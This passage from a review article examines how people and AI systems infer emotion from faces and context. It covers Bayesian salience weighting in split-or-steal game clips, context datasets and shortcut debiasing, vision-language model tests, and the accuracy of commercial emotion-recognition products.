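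The researchers used software to score each clip's expressiveness from facial action units, gaze, head movement and the motion of 512 points on the face. On 24 clips, these scores correlated at 0.61 with people's ratings of expressiveness. The researchers then divided the 100 clips into thirds by score. In the most expressive third, 82 percent of the judgments based on both face and situation were closer to the face-only judgments than to the situation-only ones. In the least expressive third, face and situation had about equal influence.

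To build this into the formula, Han and Gratch added a salience weight, w:

P(e|c,f) ∝ P(e|f)^w × P(e|c)^(1−w) ÷ P(e)

The weight on the face rises from 0.5 for the least expressive clip to 1 for the most expressive, where the situation no longer counts. The table shows the results of applying the new formula to the cheated player, again with equal priors.

| | Joy | Anger | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
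| Face alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Situation alone | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Original formula | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| With salience, w = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| With salience, w = 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The 82 percent figure comes from a small sample. If each clip counted once, it would mean about 27 of 33 clips, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 66 to 91 percent. All the clips were among the most expressive reactions to their outcome, so even the "least expressive" third may contain few blank faces. The original formula might also predict much of this pattern by itself, if annotators agree more about expressive faces. Checking whether the new formula fits people's judgments more closely than the original would be a better test.

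### How much the predictions improved

Han and Gratch first used human labels for both the face and the situation, and compared the formula's predictions with the judgments of people who were given both. Adding salience raised the correlation for valence from 0.743 to 0.870. For the emotion labels, it reduced the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from 0.308 to 0.146. KL divergence measures how far predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, and is zero when they are identical.

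They then replaced the human labels with automatic estimates. Face software estimated the emotion from the clip, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, estimated it from a description of the game and the outcome. The table shows the KL divergence for three face programs. Facet is a commercial product, EAC is a network trained on other face images, and the LSTM is a network the researchers trained on this corpus to follow movement over time.

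| Face program | Face alone | Plus situation | Plus salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet | 2.437 | 2.065 | 1.975 |
| EAC | 1.525 | 0.967 | 0.938 |
| LSTM | 0.581 | 0.537 | 0.347 |

For Facet and EAC, most of the improvement came from adding the situation, and salience contributed little. The reverse was true for the LSTM. For valence, salience raised the correlation for one program, EmoNet, from 0.528 to 0.584, but lowered it for another, Blueskeye, from 0.653 to 0.620. The average squared error fell slightly for both.

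In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini did the whole task. It received four frames from each clip and judged the face, then the situation, then the two together. Its correlation with people's valence ratings was 0.201 from the face alone, 0.584 with the outcome, and 0.680 when the researchers also gave it the expressiveness score and instructions for using it. For emotion labels, KL divergence fell from 0.676 to 0.549 and then to 0.524. Adding the outcome again made more difference than adding salience. The researchers chose four frames because that number worked best when they tried between two and six. They do not mention using separate clips to make this choice, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

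Most automatic systems did worse on clips in which the player had been cheated or both players had stolen. Han, Yau and colleagues (2024) report results for each outcome in *In-Depth Analysis of Emotion Recognition through Knowledge-Based Large Language Models*, a supplement to their earlier study. When the LSTM and GPT-4 supplied the estimates and the program had to pick one label, its F1 score was 0.861 when both players had split, 0.510 when both had stolen and 0.192 when the player had been cheated. With human labels in the same formula, the score for cheated players was 0.753. The researchers explain that joy and surprise were nearly tied in many of these clips, so a small error in the probabilities could change the label the program picked.

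The formula also has trouble correcting a face program that misses an emotion entirely. If the program gives surprise a probability of zero, multiplying by the situation's estimate still gives zero. Facet and EAC were both poor at recognising surprise. A language model can raise a probability that the face program set too low. In the 2024 study, using GPT-4 instead of the formula to combine the face program's output with the outcome reduced KL divergence from 1.829 to 0.648 for Facet and from 1.330 to 0.597 for EAC.

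### Whether salience explains the gain

Han and Gratch made the weight depend on expressiveness and also made the two exponents add up to 1. In the original formula, each exponent is 1, so they add up to 2. At w = 0.5, the new formula takes the square root of each probability, which makes the result less extreme than the original formula's.

That change could improve the predictions even if expressiveness made no difference. Suppose both players split, and the face and the situation each give probabilities of 0.7 for joy, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for anger. With equal priors, the original formula treats the agreement as extra evidence and raises joy to 0.91. The new formula leaves all three probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of w. If people who have both kinds of information also give those probabilities, the KL divergence is 0.19 for the original formula and 0 for the new one.

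The annotators' judgments suggest that something like this happened. When both players had split, joy averaged 71 percent when annotators saw only the face and 69 percent when they also knew the outcome, so knowing the good outcome did not make them more confident that the player felt joy.

The new formula also gives the face more weight than the situation in almost every clip, because w is never below 0.5. If annotators relied more on faces throughout, a constant weight such as 0.75 might work just as well. Han and Gratch report no test with a constant weight, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from salience.

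Comparing the two studies raises further doubts. Both applied the original formula to human emotion labels for what appear to be the same 100 clips, but the 2024 study reports a root-mean-square error of 0.092 and the 2025 study reports 0.122. The new formula, which adds salience, reduces the 2025 error to 0.093, which is no better than the original formula's result in 2024. KL divergence, however, was lower in 2025 (0.308) than in 2024 (0.441). Han and Gratch do not explain these differences.

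The choice of language model may matter as much as salience. With the LSTM and GPT-4 but no salience, the 2024 study reached a KL divergence of 0.346, almost the same as the 0.347 that Han and Gratch reached with GPT-4o mini and salience. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the 2024 study's divergence was 0.809.

Ortega and colleagues compared their Bayesian model with a plain average of the ratings for the person and the context, a kind of control the split-or-steal study lacks. In their first experiment, 593 people rated still frames from videos. The average correlated at 0.895 with ratings of the whole picture, compared with 0.872 for the model.

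### When the face depends on the situation

An experiment by Ong and colleagues shows how the independence assumption can fail. They replaced the faces with short remarks that the character made after spinning the wheel. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the character's happiness at 2.66 when they knew only that the character had said "dang", 8.18 when they knew only that the character had won a large prize, and 8.75 when they knew both. Multiplying the separate judgments would normally give a rating between the first two, but the combined rating was higher than either because the win had turned "dang" from a sign of disappointment into a sign of delight.

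The situation can reverse the meaning of a smile. Han, Yau and colleagues describe a player who smiled wryly while mouthing profanity at her partner. Annotators who did not know the outcome missed the profanity.

Han, Hoegen and colleagues studied 100 people in Oxford who played the same game, then watched clips of themselves and their partners and rated how positive or negative each person's emotion had been. In an earlier report on these players, expressions and outcomes each helped predict players' ratings of their own feelings, and the effect of one did not depend on the other. When players rated their partners, however, the outcome changed how they interpreted the partner's expression. The difference suggests that a rule that predicts observers' judgments may not work for felt emotion. It does not by itself refute Bayesian cue integration, which combines probabilities and need not produce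 effects that add up on a valence scale.

In *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) tested the original formula on the 604 actors' portraits and written scenes described earlier. They estimated the priors by asking 45 people how likely they were to see each emotion in daily life. Judgments of the scene and face together correlated at 0.865 with judgments of the scene alone, 0.840 with the formula's predictions and 0.660 with judgments of the face alone. The formula did better than the scene alone only for amusement and happiness.

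The formula did much worse on the size of its errors. Its root-mean-square error was 0.071, compared with 0.075 for the face alone and 0.042 for the scene alone. The formula may again have made probabilities too extreme, though Goel and colleagues did not test that explanation. They suggest that observers may expect the situation to affect the face directly. For example, a person angry with their boss will probably look different from someone angry with a driver who cut them off.

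Their results seem to conflict with the finding that expressive faces dominate in the split-or-steal clips. In a nationally representative American sample, the scene alone best predicted the judgments of 77 percent of people, and the face alone those of only 4 percent. The materials may explain much of the difference. The actors' portraits were still and came with detailed scenes, whereas the game clips showed moving faces chosen for their expressiveness, each paired with one of only four outcomes.

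The balance between face and situation can also shift within the same kind of game. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, Gratch mentions an earlier study in which the context predicted players' judgments of their opponents' emotions better than the opponents' expressions did. A fixed preference for either is therefore unlikely to work everywhere.

Researchers have since applied similar models to AI systems. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) uses one, with the same kind of independence assumption, to explain how vision-language models weigh text against images when the two conflict.

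### A situation that fits in one sentence

The game makes context unusually easy to supply. The language model receives a short explanation of the rules and one sentence about who split and who stole, so it does not have to work out from the video what is happening, which events matter or what the player wants. Han, Yau and colleagues say their method suits activities with clear outcomes, such as poker or negotiations. They expect difficulties with activities such as an interview about depression, where a program would need a running description of events.

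Even in the game, a one-sentence description of the situation omits information that could change the meaning of a face. It doesn't include whether the partner had cooperated in earlier rounds, so a first betrayal is described the same way as a fifth. It also omits the partner's reaction. Gratch describes a round in which a woman looked sad after losing, her partner mimicked her expression, and both then smiled. The outcome could explain her sadness but not her smile. In the 2024 study, annotators who judged both the face and the situation also saw the partner's reaction, so they had information that the formula lacked.

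Players' views of the outcome may also matter. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) tests language models on written versions of the dilemma that vary what each character chose, how fair the outcome seems, and who is accountable for it. The models must infer emotions from these details, and also infer the outcome and the character's view of it from a stated emotion.

In the 2025 study, Han and Gratch used perceived emotion as the standard because they wanted to predict how a player would look to someone who knew the outcome. This is useful for studying cooperation, since players use each other's expressions to decide what to do next, but less useful for finding out whether a cheated player is upset. The salience weight, w, could even make that harder. In the worked example, raising w to 0.9 changed a tie between joy and anger into a clear preference for joy, although people who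 have been cheated may smile broadly.

Han and Gratch cite some research suggesting that judgments made with context match people's own reports, but they did not check this for their 100 clips. An earlier study cited by Han, Hoegen and colleagues gives reason for caution. In that study, players of this kind of game were poor at predicting their partners' emotions, even though they knew the outcome and could see their partners' faces.

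## Reading emotion from whole scenes with neural networks and language models

In the split-or-steal game, a program could receive the situation as one sentence, but a program that works on ordinary photographs or films has to find the relevant context in the images. Researchers began building large datasets for this purpose in the late 2010s, and much of the later work relies on two of them, EMOTIC and CAER.

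### EMOTIC and CAER

EMOTIC (from "emotions in context") contains 23,571 photographs with labels for 34,320 people. Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues took some of the pictures from two existing image collections and found the rest through Google searches that combined places, activities and emotion words (*Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*, 2020). More than a quarter of the people have partly hidden or very blurred faces.

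Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw each photograph with a red box around one person. They selected every label that seemed to apply from a list of 26, which included happiness, anger, yearning and embarrassment. They also rated valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control the person feels) from 1 to 10.

The workers often disagreed. Their agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is close to the figure for the face-only videos in *Chehre*. Seeing the whole scene evidently does not make people agree about emotion, although the long list of labels may have lowered agreement. Each training photograph has labels from only one worker, so a network trained on EMOTIC learns from one person's opinion of each photograph, which another worker might well not have shared.

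*Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes CAER, a dataset of short video clips from 79 television shows. Three annotators judged each of 20,484 clips as angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, sad, surprised or neutral, and the researchers kept the 13,201 on which at least two annotators agreed with reasonable confidence. CAER therefore leaves out many of the hardest cases, as do the photographs used to test early smile detectors. The annotators could also hear the dialogue, whereas the networks trained on their labels received only the pictures.

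### Two-stream networks

Kosti and colleagues built a network with two branches, a design known as a two-stream network. It works in four steps:

1. One branch receives a crop of the person, including the body and any visible face. The researchers had first trained this branch to recognise objects.
2. The other branch receives the whole photograph. They had first trained it to recognise types of place, such as classrooms and ski slopes.
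3. A fusion layer joins the features from both branches and condenses them to 256 numbers.
4. From these numbers, the network calculates a score for each of the 26 emotion labels and estimates valence, arousal and dominance.

The researchers scored the labels by average precision. For each label, the network ranks everyone in the test photographs from most to least likely to have it, and average precision measures how many of the people near the top do have it. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of people who have the label, so common labels such as engagement get high scores easily.

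The network's average score over the 26 labels was at most 23.9 percent from the person alone and 27.4 percent with the scene. Adding the scene raised the scores most for suffering, from 4.9 to 18.8 percent, and sadness, from 8.1 to 19.7 percent, but hardly changed the score for happiness. It made no significant difference to the estimates of valence, arousal and dominance, although viewers in the hidden-person experiments could judge valence and arousal from context alone.

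Lee and colleagues modified the design for CAER. They covered the face in the scene branch's input, because otherwise that branch concentrated on faces too. They also let the network calculate a weight for each branch, which could differ from clip to clip:

combined features = [λF × face features, λC × context features], with λF + λC = 1

If a face is turned away, for example, the network can give it a small λF and rely more on the rest of the scene. The network was right about 74.1 percent of clips from the face alone, 71.9 percent from the scene with the face covered, and 77.0 percent from both. The benefit of adding context depended heavily on how the network combined the two branches. Without the weights or the component that selects relevant parts of the scene, adding context raised accuracy only to 74.4 percent.

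A third dataset, *VEATIC* (Ren, Ortega and colleagues, 2023), resembles the hidden-person experiments and comes from a group that included Chen and Whitney. It contains 124 silent clips, 104 of them from Hollywood films. An average of 60 people per clip rated a selected character's valence and arousal from moment to moment. The researchers then trained a network to predict the average ratings and measured its success by the concordance correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises predictions that are too high or too low overall.

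| Dataset and year of network | Measure | Person or face alone | Context alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOTIC, 2020 | Mean average precision | 23.9% | Not tested | 27.4% |
| CAER, 2019 | Accuracy | 74.1% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| VEATIC, 2023 | Concordance for valence | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

### Why the scores for context may be too high

On VEATIC, the network predicted emotion better from the context than from the character. This does not show that context is more informative, because Ren and colleagues trained the network on the first 70 percent of every clip and tested it on the remaining 30 percent. The network could have learned during training that people in a particular room were miserable, then predicted misery when it recognised the same room in the test.

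CAER has a similar problem. Lee and colleagues divided the clips at random, so two shots from the same scene could end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. A network that memorized the sets and costumes would do better on the test clips, but not on a new show.

The CAER network did much worse on new material, correctly classifying only 38.7 percent of clips in AFEW, another collection of film and television scenes. When the researchers trained it on AFEW itself, context raised accuracy from 41.9 to 43.1 percent, a smaller gain than on CAER. The scene branch may not be the cause of the low transfer score, since face-only networks also lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. To find out, the researchers would have had to test each branch on shows absent from the training data.

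### Results with CLIP

Newer systems often use CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Its features capture objects, activities and types of place. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) reports that a CLIP-based model reached 75.4 percent on CAER without context and 81.8 percent with it. Context added 6.4 points, more than twice the gain for the 2019 network, while the score without context was barely higher than that network's. Most of the progress on this dataset has therefore come from better use of the surroundings or better recognition of familiar scenes.

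*A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (Abbas, Umair and Hameed, 2026) kept the two-stream design but used CLIP for the scene and a small conventional network for the crop of the person. The model achieved a mean average precision of 34.5 percent on EMOTIC, compared with 27.4 for the original network. EmotiCon, a more complex 2020 system that also used depth and interactions between people, had already reached 35.5. The systems differ in training and evaluation, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress on EMOTIC has been slow.

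The improvement over the original network is also uneven. Average precision rose from 58.3 to 80.3 percent for happiness, but fell from 14.1 to 10.4 percent for fear and from 18.8 to 10.3 percent for surprise. For embarrassment, it remained below 4 percent. Abbas and colleagues did not test either branch alone, so their results do not show how much of the score comes from the scene.

They did test several additions to the model:

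| Version | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Person and CLIP scene branches | 34.52% |
| With extra training weight on rare labels | 34.46% |
| With scene bias subtracted | 34.42% |
| With a causal adjustment for scene | 34.04% |

None of the additions helped. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so differences of a tenth of a point may be due to chance. The last two rows show results for simplified versions of methods for removing shortcuts.

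### Why context is hard to model

Nobody can list in advance every detail of a scene that might matter for reading emotion. In one EMOTIC photograph, a child with an apple looks annoyed and another child with chocolate looks happy. The relevant fact is who has the chocolate, which a label such as "kitchen" or "children eating" would omit. Abbas and colleagues point out that their model combines one summary of the person with one summary of the scene, so it cannot identify which object the person is holding.

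Much of the context is also outside the picture or in the past. Ren and colleagues describe a clip in which a viewer who had missed the preceding fight could read a woman's last expression as happiness or astonishment. The CAER network averages predictions that each cover 1.6 seconds of video, or 16 frames sampled at ten per second. For people working with a robot, *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* lists the state of the task and the robot's recent actions among the things that affect emotion, but a camera aimed at the worker may not record either.

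A single scene can contain people in opposite states, like the two children. VEATIC includes 13 clips that viewers rated twice, once for each of two characters, so the same frames have different correct answers depending on the character. These clips are a good test of whether a system's output depends on the person or only on the scene. The network that Ren and colleagues trained would do poorly on this test, because it received whole frames, apparently without being told which character to rate. The usual average scores can hide this weakness. *High-Level Context Representation for Emotion Recognition in Images* (2023) reports 30.0 percent on EMOTIC for a program with only a context branch, higher than the original network scored using both the person and the scene.

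Unusual combinations of emotion and situation rarely appear in training data. CAER has 4,579 neutral clips but only 514 fearful ones, about six or seven per show. A developer looking for frightened people at birthday parties might find none. More data of the same kind would mostly add common combinations, such as happy people at parties.

Finally, the labels record perceived emotion. Kosti and colleagues call these emotions "apparent", although *High-Level Context Representation for Emotion Recognition in Images* describes the same pictures as showing "real, felt emotions". As in the study of online videos, the annotators saw the scene when they chose the labels, so adding context may help partly because the network learns the annotators' expectations. If they expect people at work to be annoyed, for example, a network that can detect offices will predict the label "annoyance" better.

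Labelling conventions cause further errors. Jamróz and colleagues note that annotators usually have to pick one main emotion even when a face seems to show several. ExpW, one of the datasets in their tests, contains many faces labelled neutral, and a network trained on it labelled too many faces in another dataset as neutral. EMOTIC avoids the forced choice by allowing several labels, but its categories overlap. When an annotator selected annoyance for someone, there was a 46 percent chance that the person was also labelled with anger.

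### When a beach means happy

Kosti and colleagues found that EMOTIC's labels varied with the type of place. The labels for people on ski slopes often included anticipation and excitement, while sadness and annoyance were more common in pictures of workplaces than in pictures of sports. Some of these differences probably exist in real life, but others may come from the researchers' search terms, which combined places with emotions.

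A network can use such associations as a shortcut. If 450 of 500 people photographed on beaches are happy and 450 of 500 photographed in hospitals are sad, a program that labels people happy whenever it detects sand, and sad otherwise, will be right 90 percent of the time. But it will be wrong about all 100 exceptions, the sad people on beaches and the happy people in hospitals. If the developer tests it on more photographs from the same source, it will again score about 90 percent.

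Researchers have tried to remove shortcuts with methods from causal statistics. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) treats biased context as a confounder, meaning something that influences both the input and the label and so creates a misleading link between them. The standard correction changes how much each type of scene counts. An ordinary prediction from a person's appearance is in effect

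P(emotion | person) = Σ P(emotion | person, scene) × P(scene | person)

where Σ means adding up over all types of scene. The corrected version replaces the last term with P(scene), the overall frequency of each scene.

Suppose a dataset in which 80 percent of the faint smiles appear on beaches, where annotators call 90 percent of them happy, and the rest appear in offices, where annotators call 40 percent happy. The ordinary prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If beaches make up only 30 percent of all the pictures, the corrected prediction is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The correction keeps a faint smile from counting as strong evidence of happiness merely because most faint smiles in the dataset appear on beaches.

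Another approach subtracts the effect of the scene. *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (2024) compares the prediction for a complete picture with a prediction based on the context alone. For example, a network might give a picture of a woman on a beach a score of 3.0 for happy and 1.5 for sad. If the same picture with the woman hidden scores 2.5 for happy and −0.5 for sad, subtracting these scores leaves 0.5 for happy and 2.0 for sad, and the prediction changes from happy to sad.

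The method improved recognition of some emotions and worsened recognition of others. In one network, average precision rose from 18.7 to 27.2 percent for sadness but fell from 31.9 to 19.8 percent for doubt or confusion. The losses may arise because subtraction also removes legitimate evidence. A funeral, for example, is a good reason to expect sadness before looking at anyone's face.

Whether an association is a shortcut depends partly on where the system will be used. If people on real beaches are usually happy, a system should treat happiness as the default there and let a person's appearance override it. If the association comes from search results or from the kinds of pictures people post, it will cause errors elsewhere. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from the dataset alone.

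This also limits what the failed additions in the study by Abbas and colleagues can show. The researchers suggest that CLIP's scene features overlap with the information that debiasing tries to remove. But their test photographs also came from EMOTIC, so any shortcut in the training data probably still worked in the test. A method that removes a shortcut could lower the score on such a test and still improve results elsewhere.

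### Vision-language models when the face is hidden

Vision-language models learn about people and situations from large collections of text and images, so they can name an emotion without training on a dataset such as EMOTIC. A user can also give them facts that the picture does not show. In the split-or-steal experiments in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, GPT-4o mini's judgments were much closer to people's when it was given the outcome of the game. It is less clear how well these models identify context that a user has not supplied.

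In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this by covering faces in photographs. One of their datasets, HECO, shows people in natural settings. The researchers asked three models to choose among six emotions and neutral, with two kinds of prompt. In the plain prompt, they asked only for a label. In the guided prompt, they explained that emotions cause physical reactions and asked the model to describe the visible body parts, the likely inner sensations and the scene. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the labels.

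| Model | Plain, face visible | Plain, face covered | Guided, face visible | Guided, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |

Covering the face cut each model's score by about half with the plain prompt, but lowered Gemini's by only three points with the guided prompt. The body and scene therefore contained useful information that Gemini could interpret but used only when the prompt pointed to it.

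To investigate the failure, Saim and colleagues asked Llama a simple question about emotion and mapped which parts of the picture it gave the most weight. Llama gave the most weight to the face when it was visible, especially the mouth. When the face was covered, the model either still gave the most weight to the covered area or shifted weight away from it, but not to the body.

The guided prompt changed what the models wrote. When faces were visible, 41 percent of the body parts they mentioned belonged to the head or face and 17 percent to the limbs. When faces were covered, 5 percent belonged to the head or face and 50 percent to the limbs. These descriptions do not prove that the limbs determined the models' answers, because a model's explanation may be wrong about what it relied on, as viewers of the tennis players often were.

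The study has no human scores for the covered photographs, so part of the decline may be unavoidable. Some close-up pictures contained almost nothing useful once the face was covered, and the models often output "neutral".

Models may also be worse than people at recognizing negative emotions. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested three models on emotional gestures. People correctly identified about 76 percent of positive gestures and 77 percent of negative ones, while the best model correctly identified about 85 percent of the positive gestures but only 59 percent of the negative ones. A model with this bias could mistake distress for enthusiasm even when its average score looked respectable.

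### Newer models on incomplete videos

Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested seven newer models on 2,000 video segments. Some segments had blurred or heavily degraded faces, some had no sound and some had no picture. The models chose among seven emotion labels that were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash had the best overall F1 score, 46.6 percent, and GPT-5 mini scored 33.5 percent. The test did not include the largest models from Google or OpenAI, which might do better.

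Four of the conditions come closest to separating the face from its context. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Everything available | No sound, face visible | No sound, facial details missing | No sound, face heavily degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 48.1% | 46.0% | 35.6% | 50.3% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.1% | 47.1% | 40.9% | 47.9% |

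When they had only silent video with a heavily degraded face, these models were still right about half the time. Much of that accuracy must have come from the body and scene. But all seven models did better with a heavily degraded face than with one that had lost only its details, the opposite of what one would expect if the face were useful.

One explanation is that a slightly blurred face misleads the models, while a badly degraded one makes them rely on other cues. A simpler explanation is that some conditions may have had easier clips, since the clips seem to differ between conditions. Jia and colleagues conclude that sound compensates for an unreliable face, because Gemini scored 13 points lower without sound when facial details were missing. When faces were heavily degraded, however, Gemini scored only one point lower without sound, and GPT-5 mini scored higher. Testing every model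 on the same clips in every condition would show whether differences between the clips explain these results.

The researchers also asked each model to describe the face, body, scene and sound before naming an emotion. Qwen3.5-plus then scored the descriptions and the reasoning from 0 to 10. Its own answers averaged 6.7 for describing what was there and 5.3 for inferring emotion from it, and every other model showed a similar gap. Its scores may be biased towards its own answers, although they agreed closely with those of three experts on 173 samples.

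*VIBE* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error behind such a gap. A model may invent a cue that is not in the video, such as tears in a shot of an empty table, or it may identify a cue correctly and misinterpret its social meaning. A model that reports tears at a wedding and concludes that the bride is miserable has probably made the second kind of error. Higher-resolution video might help with the first kind but would do little for the second.

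Low scores may also result from how researchers extract a model's answers. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, while the benchmark required models to rate exactly 25 emotions per face in written text. The models fell below or above the level of agreement among the experts, depending on how Hallmen extracted their ratings. The portraits show faces alone, but the same caution applies to tests with context.

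### When the cues conflict

Researchers can hide a cue to test whether a system works without it, or use clips in which cues conflict to see which one the system relies on more. In *EmoMM*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts among words, voice and video in 4,000 clips of people speaking Chinese or English. Annotators had judged each clip's words, sound and silent video separately, as well as the whole clip. A clip counted as a conflict if at least one separate judgment was positive and the overall judgment negative, or the reverse.

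The researchers gave several models every combination of words, voice and video and measured how much each input added to accuracy on average. Video contributed 33.3 percent of the total when the inputs agreed and 20.8 percent when they conflicted. The models relied most on the words, then the voice and then the video, even when the video supported the correct answer.

Too much background was part of the problem. A model divides video into small pieces, and most of them showed walls, furniture or other areas that did not change. When Sun and colleagues removed everything except the person, adding video improved the results instead of slightly worsening them. This is consistent with the evidence that scenes are informative, because the room behind someone talking to a camera may have nothing to do with how they feel, unlike the court behind a tennis player.

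An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025), contains 1,500 film and television clips. In 500, the picture indicates the correct emotion and the sound conflicts with it; in another 500, the reverse is true; and in the rest, the two agree. According to Sun and colleagues, models in that study relied too much on sound. However, AI models produced some of the labels, so the reference answers may contain the same errors as the systems being tested.

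These models do not seem to weigh cues as people do. Viewers in the hidden-person experiments used the context without being told where to look. The models relied heavily on the face when it was visible, performed better with prompts about the body, and relied more on words than on pictures when the two conflicted. The comparison is indirect because few of the studies gave people and models the same altered material. None repeated the experiment that put a disgusted face on an angry body, which would allow a much closer comparison.

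### How to test whether a system uses context

A better test would use the same recordings in every condition, change one part at a time, and compare the system with human viewers who saw the same altered recordings. The table shows the expected results for three kinds of system.

| Change | System that relies on the face | System that relies on the scene | System that combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
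| Cover the face | Accuracy falls sharply | Little change | Accuracy falls somewhat |
| Cover the scene | Little change | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls somewhat |
| Put the same face in a new scene | Same answer | Answer follows the scene | Answer changes if the face fits both scenes |
| Ask about someone else in the scene | Answer follows the new face | Same answer | Answer depends on the new face and that person's part in events |

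Current image editing can produce some of the material. The 2026 paper *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* used pairs of pictures in which the person and background stayed the same but the expression became neutral. It checked that face-recognition programs still matched the person and that vision-language models classified the backgrounds as the same in more than 96 percent of pairs. If a system gives the same answer after a broad smile is edited out, the smile was not influencing that answer.

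The developer should also hold out combinations of emotion and scene. In the example with beaches and hospitals, the training set would contain happy people on beaches and sad people in hospitals, and the test set would contain the reverse. A program that detects only sand would get every test picture wrong. For film clips, the shows and actors in the test set should not appear in the training data, so that remembering a set or a costume gives no advantage. This separation is harder to guarantee for vision-language models, which may already have learned from the same films or photographs.

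Self-report is the most difficult part. Nobody in EMOTIC or CAER told the researchers how they felt, and edited pictures can show only whether a system's answers change as people's do. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, propose a benchmark with separate labels for expressed and felt emotion. They point out that conflicting cues don't necessarily mean someone is hiding an emotion, since mixed feelings can look the same. If annotators supply both labels, though, the label for felt emotion will still record the emotion they perceive.

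A developer could instead record people in real situations and ask them about their feelings soon afterwards. The experiment with the broken web form could serve as a model if half the participants saw the funny video first and the form and the video lasted equally long. Participants who smile in much the same way at both would show whether the system uses the situation to interpret a face. Those who find the broken form funny would show whether the system still uses the face, because a system that had only learned that broken forms are frustrating would get all of them wrong.

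## Commercial emotion readers: claims, tests and legal limits

Most emotion recognition products have relied on context-free recognition, which Gratch calls "context-ignorant".

### What vendors promise and what their programs estimate

Gratch's main example is Affectiva, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its marketing, Affectiva offered to tell clients "how your customers and viewers feel" from video of their faces alone. According to its documentation, however, the program estimates what observers who also lack context would say the face is showing, which is perceived rather than felt emotion.

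Another product, Emoreader, was trained on 72,800 faces of 3,092 actors, so its labels reflect the emotions that the actors posed. Gratch also draws on the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing's survey of marketing claims. Many of the surveyed products are marketed as providing information about individuals, for example by identifying a particular customer as angry.

Accuracy claims can be hard to interpret. Scientific American's 2020 article *Expression of Doubt* reports that Affectiva had trained its software on more than 7 million faces from 87 countries and put its accuracy "in the 90th percentile". A percentile ranks a result against others, so this is not an error rate. The company declined to comment on the science behind its algorithm. Neurodata Lab, another vendor, acknowledged that faces vary but argued that some displays accompany emotional episodes more often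 than chance. That is true, but the link is too weak for judging one person. Ekman, whose theory underlies many of these products, wrote to several of the largest software companies asking for evidence that their methods worked, but none had replied.

Many researchers also use a commercial emotion reader called FaceReader, which the Dutch company Noldus distributes. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a study of adults' facial expressions and self-assessment, lists six emotions, valence, arousal, heart rate and even personality characteristics among the program's outputs. The study also cites the developer's figure of 96 percent accuracy as a reason to trust the program.

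*Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* explains how such programs typically label emotions. They detect a limited set of action units (20 in version 8 of FaceReader) and match combinations of them to emotions. Sadness, for example, typically corresponds to AU1, AU4 and AU15, which raise the inner brows, lower the brows and pull down the lip corners. The output "sad" therefore means only that a face resembles the display that basic-emotion researchers propose for sadness.

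### Eight products against human observers

*A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested eight companies' products on 937 short videos. In 467 videos, people posed one of six emotions on request. The other 470 show students reacting to scenes from films and television. These reactions were elicited and filmed from the front in good light, though the paper calls them spontaneous.

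Fourteen people also watched all the videos and labeled each one with one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion". They were right 72.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 53.9 percent for the programs.

| Product and company | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Human observers | 72.5% |
| Facet (Emotient) | 61.9% |
| FaceReader (VicarVision) | 57.3% |
| EmotionRecognition (Neurodata Lab) | 56.8% |
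| FaceAnalysis (Visage Technologies) | 55.1% |
| Cognitive Services (Microsoft) | 52.6% |
| Affdex (Affectiva) | 50.5% |
| EmotionalTracking (MorphCast) | 48.6% |
| FaceVideo (CrowdEmotion) | 48.4% |

The most accurate program was no longer on sale, because Apple had bought Emotient.

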